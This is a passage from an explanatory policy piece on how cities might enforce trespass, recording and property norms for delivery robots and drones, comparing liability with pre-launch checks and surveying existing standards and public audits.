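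Some people would rely on liability alone to enforce these rules. A company knows its robots better than any regulator does, and the threat of paying for harm gives it a reason to fix them. Courts hear only cases where something has gone wrong, whereas advance checks delay every company, including careful ones. Tests also cannot anticipate everything that happens on a real street.

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell argued that liability works well when companies know more about the risks than regulators do, and when lawsuits cost less than supervising everyone. It works badly when companies cannot pay for the harm they cause, or when victims are unlikely to sue.

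For robots on private land, the last condition matters most, since few people would sue over one trip across a lawn and even fewer over a recording they don't know about. Small fines may not change behavior much either. Waymo's parking fines in San Francisco since January 2025 have totaled nearly $1 million, or about $120 a ticket, and the number of tickets has kept increasing.

Checks done beforehand also have a weakness: a company may update its software every few weeks, and repeating 3,000 visits for each update would be impractical. O'Keefe and colleagues propose requiring companies to build AI agents that obey the law. If robots had to meet the same requirement, someone would still need to check that they did.

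The best arrangement is probably a small check before launch, followed by unannounced visits and penalties large enough to offset undetected breaches. If inspectors find one breach in 50, a fine of 50 times the harm would give the company roughly the right incentive. The check before launch should focus on recording, because unlawful recording is hard to detect and a company cannot reliably take back a video once others have copied it. Trespass is easier to see from outside, so a city could rely more on checks after launch to catch it.

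### Existing standards and public audits

Standards already exist for parts of an audit. Besides the ethical black box draft and MDS, IEEE 7001 defines levels of transparency for autonomous systems, IEEE 1616 covers event recorders in motor vehicles, and ISO 13482 covers the physical safety of personal care robots. None of them includes a test for whether a robot stays off private land, avoids recording private conversations or leaves other people's belongings alone. Benchmarks such as NormAct and EAPrivacy test related norms, but on AI models in simulated or written scenes, not on a company's working fleet.

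ASSURE's drone study is the closest thing to a public audit of robots' conduct. Its researchers compared flights with federal limits, using data from a detection company's receivers rather than from the drones' operators, and published the results. The follow-up, *Analyze Drone Traffic*, reports that a significant share of flights exceeded the FAA's altitude limits for particular areas near airports, and that problems with data quality continued. Neither study examined whether drones had a landowner's permission or what their cameras recorded.

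Even basic safety findings on pavement robots can be hard to get, as the petition over Chicago's pilot showed. No published audit appears to have tested a commercial delivery fleet on trespass, recording or property norms.
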